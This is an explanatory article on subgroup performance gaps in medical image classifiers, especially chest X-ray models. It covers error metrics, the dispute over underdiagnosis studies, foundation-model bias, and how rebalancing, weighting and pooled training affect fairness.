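# Rebalancing and pooled training as remedies for subgroup disparities, and how pooling can hide bias within the component datasets

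## Background: subgroup gaps and the ways to change training data

A medical image classifier is a model that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for each disease on a fixed list. Developers usually judge it by its overall results across all test patients. A model can do well by that standard and still miss disease more often in women than in men, or in one ethnic group than in another. A subgroup gap is a difference in an error rate or performance score between groups of people.

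The usual remedies for subgroup gaps change the training data. Developers alter how much each group counts in training (rebalancing), or they train one model on several datasets together (pooled training). Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays. Several hospitals have published large collections of these images that record patients' age and sex and, in some cases, race.

### How a classifier learns

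Training needs a large set of images with labels: for each disease, 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. The classifier itself is usually a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns the pixels of an image into a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. A loss function measures how far the score lies from the label. A common choice for chest X-rays is binary cross-entropy,

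$$\ell = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is the label and $p$ the score. For a sick patient, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, fed their network 16 images at a time. After each batch the training program computes the loss and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and it goes through the whole dataset this way several times.

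Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all training examples. An average gives every example the same weight, so it gives a large group more weight than a small one. If group $k$ makes up a fraction $\alpha_k$ of the training set (its group share) and the model's average loss in that group is $R_k$, then

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_k \alpha_k R_k .$$

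If a training set is 90% men and 10% women, a change that lowers the men's loss by 0.02 improves the average even if it raises the women's loss by 0.17. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss in some small group.

This trade-off only exists where the model cannot fit both groups well at once. Modern networks are often large enough to fit every training image almost perfectly, which brings the training loss close to zero for both groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the model can still perform badly on the small group, because what it learned from a few examples carries over less well to new ones. A small group share can therefore lead to a gap through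 either the training objective or generalisation.

### From a score to a decision, and the ways to count errors

A clinic has to turn a score such as 0.37 into a decision to call the patient back or send them home. It usually does this with a threshold, counting scores above it as positive and scores below it as negative. Lowering the threshold catches more sick patients but also causes more false alarms among healthy ones.

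The table shows invented counts for a model that flags X-rays as showing disease. The test set has 600 men and 400 women. A fifth of each group has the disease, and the model uses the same threshold for everyone.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, flagged (true positives) | 96 | 52 |
| Sick, not flagged (false negatives) | 24 | 28 |
| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 48 | 16 |
| Healthy, not flagged (true negatives) | 432 | 304 |

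The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of sick patients whom the model flags. It flags 96 of 120 sick men (80%) and 52 of 80 sick women (65%), so the subgroup gap in TPR is 15 percentage points, to the women's disadvantage. The false-negative rate is the share of sick patients whom the model misses, which is 20% for men and 35% for women. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags, which is 10% for men and 5% for women.

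*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the best-known standard for judging such a gap. A model satisfies equality of opportunity if its TPR is the same in every group. In the paper's lending example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. In diagnosis, sick patients in every group should have the same chance of detection. The paper's stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires equal false-positive rates, and the model in the table fails both. With more than two groups, there is no single obvious gap, so some studies report the difference between the best and worst groups and others compare each group with the median.

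In the same table, the model misses more disease in women, yet its accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 89% for women and 88% for men. This is because healthy patients outnumber sick ones four to one, so the women's fewer false alarms outweigh their additional missed cases. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it is lowest, depends on how researchers define the groups, so a reported value means little without that definition. If the groups are men and women, worst-group accuracy is 88%, and men are the worst-off group. Sagawa and colleagues instead define a group as a combination of an attribute and a label, which here gives four groups: sick women, healthy women, sick men and healthy men. With these groups, worst-group accuracy is 65%, and sick women are the worst-off group.

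One common measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the area under the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) uses the AUC because it is independent of the threshold, but for the same reason the AUC can miss gaps that arise from a shared threshold. For example, the two points in the table (10% false positives with 80% true positives for men, 5% with 65% for women) could lie on the same ROC curve. The AUC would then be identical for both sexes, and the 15-point gap in true-positive rates would come entirely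 from where the shared threshold falls among the women's scores.

Chest X-ray datasets also include a "no finding" label, which is 1 when the image shows none of the listed diseases. A sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy is a false positive on this label, whereas the same error on a disease label is a false negative. If "no finding" were the only label in the table's task, the 28 sick women without a flag would be false positives, giving a rate of 28 out of 80. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, call this false-positive rate the underdiagnosis rate. They distinguish it from misdiagnosis, where the model predicts the wrong disease, because a misdiagnosed patient still sees a clinician who may correct the mistake.

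They also used a single threshold for all groups, chosen to maximise the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). This is a common way to choose a threshold, and it involves no comparison between groups.

### Four public collections of chest X-rays

The same four datasets turn up in study after study.

| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Images | Patients | Female | No finding |
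|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 377,110 | about 65,000 | 48% | 33% |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 224,316 | 65,240 | 41% | 9% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | 30,805 | 44% | 54% |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 160,868 | 67,000–70,000 | 50% | 34% |

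The patients in these datasets differ more than the columns show. MIMIC-CXR, described in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2019), covers people who came through an emergency department. CheXpert includes both inpatients and outpatients, and about 16% are over 80. The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital that admits only people with an illness under study there, and just 1% of its patients are over 80. The median age in PadChest is 62.

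Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues could compare patients by race and insurance, as well as by age and sex, in only one of the three American datasets, MIMIC-CXR. Among its patients with a recorded race, 68% are White, 19% Black, 6% Hispanic and 3% Asian. The hospital collected race and insurance only for patients who entered intensive care at some point, so around 100,000 images have neither.

Nearly all of the labels come from software that processes radiologists' free-text reports, rather than from a person looking at an image. The program that Irvin and colleagues built for CheXpert searches each report for phrases that refer to any of 14 observations, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and then combines the mentions into one label per observation. Its rules have to handle phrases like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung), which a naive program would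 classify as negative because of the word "exclude". The program marks a report "no finding" if it contains no positive or uncertain mention of any disease.

MIMIC-CXR has labels from this program and from a similar one, NegBio. The NIH labels, which first covered 8 diseases and later 14, come from older text-mining tools (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017, *ChestX-ray8*). PadChest is a partial exception because physicians labeled 27% of its reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those reports labeled the rest (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019, *PadChest*).

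The underdiagnosis rate depends on the "no finding" label, which is among the harder labels to extract. On 1,000 randomly chosen Stanford reports, the CheXpert program reached an F1 score of 0.77 for this label, against an average of 0.95 over all 14 observations. For MIMIC-CXR, a radiologist checked 687 reports from a sample that deliberately over-represented disease and held only 30 truly normal reports. Only 38% of the "no finding" labels were right, but this figure makes the labels look less reliable than they are, because with so few normal reports a modest number of errors was enough to outnumber the correct labels.

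The "no finding" label also has different meanings across datasets. The NIH data shares only eight labels, including "no finding", with the other two American datasets. An NIH image labeled "no finding" has none of the diseases on the NIH list, but Stanford and Boston used a different list.

### The remedies that change the data

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Progress and Prospects for Fairness in Healthcare and Medical Image Analysis*, separate methods that change the training data from those that change the model or adjust its outputs afterwards. The changes to the data come in five main forms:

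- Resampling changes which examples the training program draws, by dropping some from the large group or repeating some from the small one.
- Weighting keeps every example once and multiplies the loss of those from chosen groups, so that errors on them cost more.
- New collection adds real patients from groups of which the dataset has too few.
- Synthetic examples are artificial images from a second, generative model; *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes classifiers that learn from such X-rays before they learn from real ones.
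- Pooling merges several datasets into one training set, as Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020) did in *CheXclusion* when they joined MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and the NIH data into 707,626 images on the eight shared labels.

Rebalancing takes two forms, resampling and weighting. Both are inexpensive because they need no new images, but for the same reason they add no information about any group beyond what the existing images contain. Pooling adds new patients, but each component dataset also has its own scanners, mix of diseases and method of labeling.

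### Few examples, few sick examples and poor results

People often say that a group is "under-represented" when they mean any of three separate things, and the remedies do not treat them alike.

A group may have few examples in the training set. *Change is Hard* (2023), which classifies the ways the mix of groups can differ between training and use, calls this attribute imbalance. For example, patients under 20 make up about 2% of MIMIC-CXR and under 1% of CheXpert.

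A group may instead have many examples but few with the disease. Imagine a training set of 10,000 men and 10,000 women in which 2,000 of the men and 200 of the women have the disease. Women make up half the data, so a developer who checks only group share will find nothing to fix. But the model has a tenth as many examples of the disease in women as in men. It can also lower its average loss by giving all women lower scores, because women in this dataset are less likely to be sick. If women are sick as often as men where the model is used, those lower scores will lead to missed diagnoses. *Change is Hard* lists this under spurious correlation, a link between attribute and label that holds in training but not in later use. Adding X-rays of women would raise their group share but help little if nearly all the new women were healthy. Counting groups by attribute and label together, as Sagawa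 and colleagues do, reveals such shortages. In one of their datasets, only 1,387 of 162,770 celebrity faces belong to blond men.

Poor results for a group are a separate problem from having few examples of it. Results are measured by running the finished model on test patients, and they can be better or worse than the group's share of the data would suggest. A disease may be harder to see in one group's images, or that group's labels may contain more mistakes, however many examples there are. *FairLLaVA* (2026), which studies models that describe X-rays in words, found that none of the baseline models did best on White patients, although they are by far the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR. The scores were almost always highest for Black patients, who have less than half as many images.

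## How overall scores hide underdiagnosis, and how test data can distort a gap

A model's overall miss rate is a weighted average of its miss rates in the separate groups, and each group's weight is its share of the sick patients. Suppose 90% of the sick patients belong to one group, where the model misses 10% of cases, and the other 10% belong to a second group, where it misses 30%. The overall miss rate is then

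$$0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 12\%.$$

If the smaller group's miss rate rises to 40%, the overall rate rises only to 13%. In a test set with 1,000 sick patients, that means ten more missed cases, and the overall count would vary by about that much from one random sample of patients to the next. The overall rate can even improve while the smaller group's results get worse. An update that cuts the larger group's miss rate from 10% to 8% and raises the smaller group's from 30% to 40% lowers the overall rate from 12% to 11.2%.

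The weights count only sick patients, so a group with many X-rays can still have little effect on the overall miss rate. Young adults are an example because their X-rays more often show no disease.

### Same AUC, different miss rates

Reporting the AUC for each group separately can still hide underdiagnosis, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. If a model lowers the score of every woman, sick or healthy, by the same amount, the women's AUC stays the same, but fewer of them reach the shared threshold.

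Suppose a network's raw scores for healthy men follow a bell curve centred on 0, and its scores for sick men follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The women's curves have the same shape but lie half a point lower, centred on −0.5 and 1.5. A threshold of 1 for everyone gives these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sick patients flagged | 84% | 69% |
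| Healthy patients flagged | 16% | 7% |

A model can learn this kind of shift from training data in which women are less often sick.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result in real X-rays. Judged by AUC, its MIMIC-CXR model detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) slightly better in Black patients (0.91) than in White patients (0.89). But at the single threshold used for everyone, it found 79% of the effusions in Black patients and 84% in White patients.

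### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues looked for such gaps on a large scale. They trained one network on each of the three American datasets and a fourth on all three together. The networks received only the images, not the patients' race, sex, age or insurance. The researchers split the patients at random into training, validation and test sets, trained each network five times from different random starting points, and averaged the results. The networks' AUCs, the usual measure of overall performance, were at or near the best published at the time.

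In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher in women than in men, and was also higher in patients who were under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates, so a shortage of examples cannot fully explain the differences. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert, but not in the NIH data.

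The authors then checked for the opposite error, a false alarm, in which the model reports disease in a healthy patient. If the model were only less accurate on one group's images, it should make more errors of both kinds in that group. Instead, the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. The authors read this as selective underdiagnosis, meaning that the model tended to label these patients healthy. However, the bell curves above give the same pattern, and the men's and women's scores there differ only in where they lie relative to the threshold. The pattern is good evidence that noise is not the sole cause, but it does not explain why the scores shifted.

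Which group looks worse off also depends on which error rate is used. For example, a model might be tested on 1,000 young patients, 200 of them sick, and 1,000 old patients, 700 of them sick. If it calls 30% of the sick young patients healthy and 15% of the sick old ones, the young have twice the underdiagnosis rate. But if it also correctly clears 90% of the healthy young patients and 70% of the healthy old ones, its "healthy" verdicts are wrong for 60 of 780 young patients (8%) and 105 of 315 old ones (33%).

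Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their data. The share of "no finding" verdicts that were wrong tended to be lower for women and younger patients than for men and older patients. They point out that when prevalence differs between groups, the groups cannot have equal rates of missed disease, false alarms and wrong "no finding" verdicts unless the model is perfect. They gave priority to missed disease because a triage system that wrongly calls a patient healthy delays that patient's care.

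*Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) describes similar gaps outside chest X-rays. A model for primary open-angle glaucoma, an eye disease, had underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis biases affecting women and people under 60, although the evidence comes from a single dataset.

### The dispute over what the gap means

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the 2021 design could not separate bias in the models from bias in the data, though they did not argue that the models were fair. They argued that the groups in these datasets may differ in at least three ways: in characteristics such as age, in how common each disease is, and in how often doctors missed disease, which would make the labels wrong more often for some groups.

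Differences in age and prevalence can produce a gap at a shared threshold even if every label is right. Among women over 40 in CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 7% of White women and 9% of Black women. Under 40, the figures are 15% and 21%. A model trained on these data is likely to favor "no finding" for young women, and with one threshold for everyone it will miss more of the young women who are sick. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that developers can correct this with resampling, weighting or adjusted thresholds, because the same appearance on an X-ray still means the same thing in every group. That no longer holds when labels are wrong, and they think relabeling may then be the only effective remedy.

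Wrong labels also distort the test, because the training and test sets came from the same data. Suppose 100 women have a disease and doctors missed it in 20 of them, so their images are labelled "no finding". A fair model that recognises the disease in all 100 appears to make 20 mistakes and so shows a gap, while an unfair model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes gets a perfect score and shows none.

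This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model as fair, but it does less to explain away the 2021 result. The fair model's apparent mistakes in the example are false alarms, but the groups that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues identified had fewer false alarms. If doctors missed disease in these groups, their errors would have hidden part of the models' underdiagnosis rather than created it.

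Labeling errors in the other direction could create the gap. Suppose that, among the same 1,000 young and 1,000 old patients, the labeling software wrongly marks 5% of the healthy ones as diseased. That adds 40 false cases to the 200 real ones among the young, and 15 to the 700 among the old. A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would then seem to miss 17% of disease in the young and 2% in the old. The same rate of labeling error raises the apparent miss rate more in a healthier group, which is a reason for caution with a label as unreliable as "no finding". Bernhardt and colleagues were especially worried about label errors in the small combined groups.

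Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised the related issue of confounders, which are other differences between the groups that could produce the gap. *Nature Medicine* published both comments and a reply to them in 2022.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already dealt with some of this in the original paper. They wrote that their labels came from clinical records and might contain doctors' biases. They also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because a sick patient whom the model misses is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. They saw problems with giving each group its own threshold. The clinic would need to know every patient's group, combining attributes would multiply the number of thresholds, and small groups have too few patients to set one accurately. Equalising both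 error rates can also require deliberately making the model worse for some groups.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A patient who goes home with untreated pneumonia suffers the same harm whether a shared threshold or a bad label caused the missed diagnosis. But someone choosing a remedy needs to know the cause, because more X-rays with the same labeling errors would not help.

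### Changing the test set and keeping the model

Glocker and colleagues tested how much of the gap came from the make-up of the test data. They trained the same type of network on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, using about 43,000 White, Asian and Black patients from each. For each model they set one threshold that gave a false-positive rate of 20% across all patients. They then kept the models the same and drew new test sets from the original ones so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and similar rates of disease.

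The table shows results for White and Black patients. The "no finding" figures are underdiagnosis rates, so lower is better, while the pleural effusion figures are true-positive rates, so higher is better.

| | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| "No finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
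| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

For "no finding", the gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR, but for pleural effusion it hardly changed. The authors conclude that the models really are worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients. The evidence for this is stronger in CheXpert, where the AUC on the resampled test set was also lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87). In MIMIC-CXR it was slightly higher (0.90 against 0.89), so the remaining gap there looks more like a shift in scores relative to the threshold than poorer recognition of the disease.

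Resampling can change underdiagnosis rates by altering which sick patients are in the test set. Changing only the ratio of sick to healthy patients should not affect these rates, because they cover only sick patients. Black patients in both datasets are younger on average than White patients and have fewer pleural effusions, so sick Black patients are probably more likely than sick White patients to have other, less obvious diseases. This fits the 2021 study, in which the sick patients whom the models missed were less likely than other sick patients to have a pleural effusion and more likely to have a lung lesion.

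On this reading, the resampled result explains the "no finding" gap but does not remove it. In the original MIMIC-CXR test set, the model classified a quarter of the sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of the sick White patients. Glocker and colleagues say such shifts would matter in the clinic.

In a second experiment, they tested each model on the other hospital's patients. The gaps mostly stayed the same. For example, the underdiagnosis rate for Black patients in MIMIC-CXR was 25% whichever dataset the model had trained on. The authors take this as a sign that the gaps come from the test sets rather than from bias in the models. That is plausible, but the swap is a weaker test than the resampling because the two training sets are similar. White patients supply over three-quarters of the images in each, and in both, Black patients are younger and more often have no finding.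 If both models learned a bias from these shared features, it would still appear after the swap.

### Gaps without a faulty model, and high scores without a good one

Even an ideal model can miss a disease more often in one group than in another on perfectly accurate data. Suppose an X-ray can show a clear sign of the disease, a faint sign or no sign, and each result indicates the same chance of disease in two groups of 100 people. The groups differ only in how many people have each result.

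| | Chance of disease | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 90% | 40 people | 20 people |
| Faint sign | 40% | 20 people | 40 people |
| No sign | 5% | 40 people | 40 people |

An ideal model gives each person exactly the chance in the table, and no model using only the X-ray could estimate the risks better. With a threshold of 50%, it flags only people with clear signs, finding 36 of the 46 sick people in group A (78%) and 18 of the 36 in group B (50%). Lowering the threshold to 30% would nearly close the gap by raising these rates to 96% and 94%, but it would also flag 12 more healthy people in group A and 24 more in group B.

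Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this is the normal case. They work through six ways in which the link between patients' features and their outcomes can differ between groups. An ideal model is certain to have equal true-positive and false-positive rates across groups in just one of the six, where the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and then only if the model does not use group membership. In the other five, a gap does not prove that the model could do better.

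They suggest adding a second evaluation that weights the test patients so that the groups resemble each other, much as resampling does. The comparison may still be invalid if inclusion in the dataset depends on the outcome or on other patient characteristics, unless researchers know how the selection worked. This could matter in MIMIC-CXR, where patients who never entered intensive care have no recorded race and so drop out of any racial comparison.

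Differences between patients can also make a model look better than it is. Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, examined a model that predicts whether patients will still be taking opioids months after surgery. The AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, even though Black patients were under 5% of the 24,040 patients and results for such a small group would usually be expected to be poor.

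Their proposed explanation is that more of the Black patients were at very high or very low risk. It is easy to rank a patient with the outcome above one without it when the first is obviously at high risk and the second obviously is not. When everyone in a group has a similar risk, most pairs are hard to rank and the AUC is lower.

To test this, the researchers matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients who had similar health, pain and neighborhood characteristics. The AUC for White patients rose to 0.88 with one match per Black patient and 0.89 with two, while the AUC for Black patients stayed at 0.93. The difference was no longer statistically significant, partly because matching discards most of the White patients. Matching removed between a third and a half of the AUC gap. A second opioid model showed a similar pattern, though its gap before matching,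 with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.59, was not statistically significant.

Ladhania and colleagues suspect that the wider spread of risk comes from "upstream bias", such as unequal access to care before any model is trained, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove this with their data. Even so, a high AUC in a minority group is not enough to show that the model serves that group well.

### Larger models, same gaps

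The models in the 2021 study learned from disease labels. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from many images and can then be used for many tasks. Some foundation models learn from X-rays and radiologists' reports, without disease labels. In principle this might avoid some labeling errors, although the reports still omit whatever the radiologists missed.

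*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, CheXzero, on five datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. To look for pneumonia, CheXzero compares the image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the better match. In MIMIC-CXR, it labelled sick patients healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms.

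On its own, that result is open to the same objections as the 2021 study. But Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model matched or beat the radiologists overall, with AUCs between 0.92 and 0.94 on three findings, yet its gaps between groups were larger than theirs. The model and the radiologists read the same images and were scored against the same reference labels, so if one group's disease were simply harder to see, the radiologists should have had trouble with it too.

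The sample is large enough to raise concern but too small to measure the gap precisely. If these images have the same mix of patients as CheXpert as a whole, only about 36 come from Black patients and fewer than 20 from Black women, and only some of those women would have any given disease.

The same caution applies to the largest gaps in the Spanish dataset, PadChest. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45. For one finding, a tracheostomy tube, the age gap was 100 points. Only 163 images showed such a tube, and adults aged 18 to 40 supply less than a tenth of PadChest's images, so this figure may rest on a handful of people and is weaker evidence than the number of findings with gaps.

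An earlier study also tested two models on the same images. In 2023, Glocker's group compared a foundation model, built from more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the US, with their own reference model on 127,118 X-rays, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*, an AuntMinnie news article, reports that, relative to the reference model's performance across all groups, the foundation model did 6.8% to 7.8% worse on "no finding" for women and 10.7% to 11.6% worse on pleural effusion for Black patients.

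It is less clear that learning without labels makes the gaps worse in general. When Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional model of similar overall quality, CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, the source of its training images, but generally larger gaps on the other four datasets.

The authors suggest that the gaps may arise because CheXzero encodes patients' demographics. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal features, which could then identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. But Glocker and colleagues had got the same AUC when they ran the same kind of test on a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. The test therefore shows that the features contain information about race, but not that the model relies on it.

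The largest of these studies is a conference abstract by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*. They used 1,304,022 X-rays to test how well three foundation models tell normal images from abnormal ones. For each model, they compared a simple method, which matches an image to typical normal and abnormal examples, with a classifier trained on the model's features. On frontal X-rays, the trained classifier raised the AUC from 0.83–0.87 to 0.95–0.97, but the gaps between groups persisted. They were largest by age, where the best-served and worst-served groups differed by up to 28 points in missed disease and up to 30 points in false alarms. The comparison did not adjust for how common or how visible disease was at each age, so it is unknown how much of these gaps comes from differences in the patients.

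### Broad groups and narrow ones

Every gap above depends on how the researchers defined the groups. The miss rate for "Asian patients" is itself a weighted average across smaller groups, so it can hide a high miss rate in one of them, just as the overall rate can.

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) evaluated five clinical risk scores on three outcomes, using data from 418,000 emergency department visits. US hospitals often record both Indian and Chinese patients as "Asian", so the researchers divided the usual categories into 26 narrower groups. They found significant differences in performance that the broad categories had concealed. According to Medical Xpress (2023), groups within one broad category often differed more from each other than the broad categories did.

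The choice of categories in the training data can also affect which patients a model works better for. Watson, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *From prediction to practice*, used records from three UK hospitals to predict kidney and liver problems during chemotherapy. They trained one version with each patient's exact ethnicity and drug regimen, and another with only broad ethnic categories and the number of drugs in the regimen. The two performed almost identically overall, but the detailed version did better for women and for Indian and Pakistani patients, and the broad version did better for men and older patients.

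The authors suggest that the difference among women arose because every breast cancer regimen in the study combined two drugs, so the broad version could not distinguish one regimen from another. The individual differences are uncertain because the comparison used a hospital with only 144 patients, and the authors plotted any group with at least ten treatment records. Still, the overall score did not show that each version performed better for different groups of patients.

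*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that training with the narrowest group labels did not always give the smallest disparity between the narrowest groups. The experiments treated Asian and Pacific Islander people as one group, as two groups, or as more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. Whichever labels were used in training, the researchers measured disparity as the largest difference in true-positive rates between the narrowest groups.

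Estimates for narrow groups are also less certain because these groups contain fewer patients. If a model misses 30% of 20 sick patients, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points in either direction. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out any group with 15 or fewer members for this reason.

The groups with the largest gaps may not match any demographic category. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for groups of patients for whom a model that detects an enlarged heart performs unusually well or badly. The 15 groups it produced differed more than the usual groups did, with true-positive rates from 10% to 98%. In the group with the 98% rate, the model also flagged 98% of the patients without an enlarged heart.

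## How resampling and weighting act on a model

If a training set has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B, standard training gives A's average loss 90% of the weight and B's 10%. A developer can make the two groups count equally in three ways.

In subsampling, the training program picks 100 of the A patients at random, discards the other 800 and trains on the 200 patients who remain. This usually happens once, before training starts. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes a variant that draws a new subsample for every epoch (each pass through the data), so that most of group A is eventually included.

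Oversampling keeps every patient and repeats each B patient nine times, which gives 900 examples from each group. Most programs do this without making copies. For each place in a batch, they choose A or B with equal probability and then choose a patient from that group at random. A batch of 16 then holds eight B patients on average, instead of one or two.

Weighting keeps every patient once and multiplies each B patient's loss by nine. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write the weighted loss as

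$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g(i)}}\,\ell_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\hat p_{g(i)}$ is the group share of that example's group. Each A patient gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each B patient gets 1/0.1, or 10, which is again nine to one. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, also divide by the number of groups. That gives weights of 0.56 and 5, but only the ratio affects which parameters have the lowest loss.

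In expectation, all three methods replace the standard average $0.9R_A + 0.1R_B$ with $0.5R_A + 0.5R_B$. A change that lowers A's loss by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.17 reduces the standard average by 0.001 but increases the rebalanced one by 0.075. Statisticians call this importance weighting. For example, a survey with too few young respondents can still estimate the whole population's views if each young person's answer counts for more.

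Weighting groups equally does not always help. Kumar and Rose simulated training sets of 5,000 people in two groups. When the same features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, rebalancing only added noise, because the model could already learn what it needed for the small group from the large group's examples. When the features predicted the outcome differently, weighting and oversampling raised the small group's AUC, but improved its true-positive rate less consistently.

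### Balancing by group, by disease, or by both

Suppose that 300 of the 900 A patients are sick, but only 10 of the 100 B patients are. A developer could balance the two groups, the two classes (sick and healthy), or all four combinations. With subsampling, the resulting training sets look like this:

| | Sick A | Healthy A | Sick B | Healthy B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 600 | 10 | 90 | 1,000 |
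| Balanced by group | 33 | 67 | 10 | 90 | 200 |
| Balanced by class | 300 | 270 | 10 | 40 | 620 |
| Balanced by both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Balancing by group gives A and B equal shares, but A patients are still more than three times as likely to be sick, so a model can still lower its loss by giving B patients lower scores. Balancing by class has the same problem, and it slightly reduces B's share of the data, from 10% to 8%. Only balancing by both removes the link between group and disease, but doing this by undersampling leaves just 40 patients. Oversampling would keep all 1,000, but each sick B patient would have to appear 60 times to match the 600 healthy A patients.

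In much of the machine-learning literature, "group balancing" means the last row of the table.

Changing the share of sick patients in the training data also changes the model's risk scores. A model trained on data in which half the patients are sick will tend to overestimate risk in a population where few are. Kumar and Rose cite several studies that found this after oversampling a rare outcome. The scores then need recalibration, or at least a new threshold.

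Removing the link can also hurt a group that really is at higher risk. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) tested weighting with logistic regression, a model with few parameters. In a minority group where the event was more common than in the majority, weighting lowered the share the model classified as positive from 12.6% to 11.1%. In a minority group where the event was less common, the share rose from 4.7% to 6.4%. If a positive result leads to treatment, weighting would lead to treatment for fewer people in the higher-risk minority and more in the lower-risk one.

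### Why weights can lose their effect

A simple model cannot fit every patient, and weights influence which patients it fits poorly. A network large enough to fit every training example does not have to trade errors on some training examples for errors on others.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favor of cats to 256 to 1 in favor of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. Networks trained with different weights also agreed on individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

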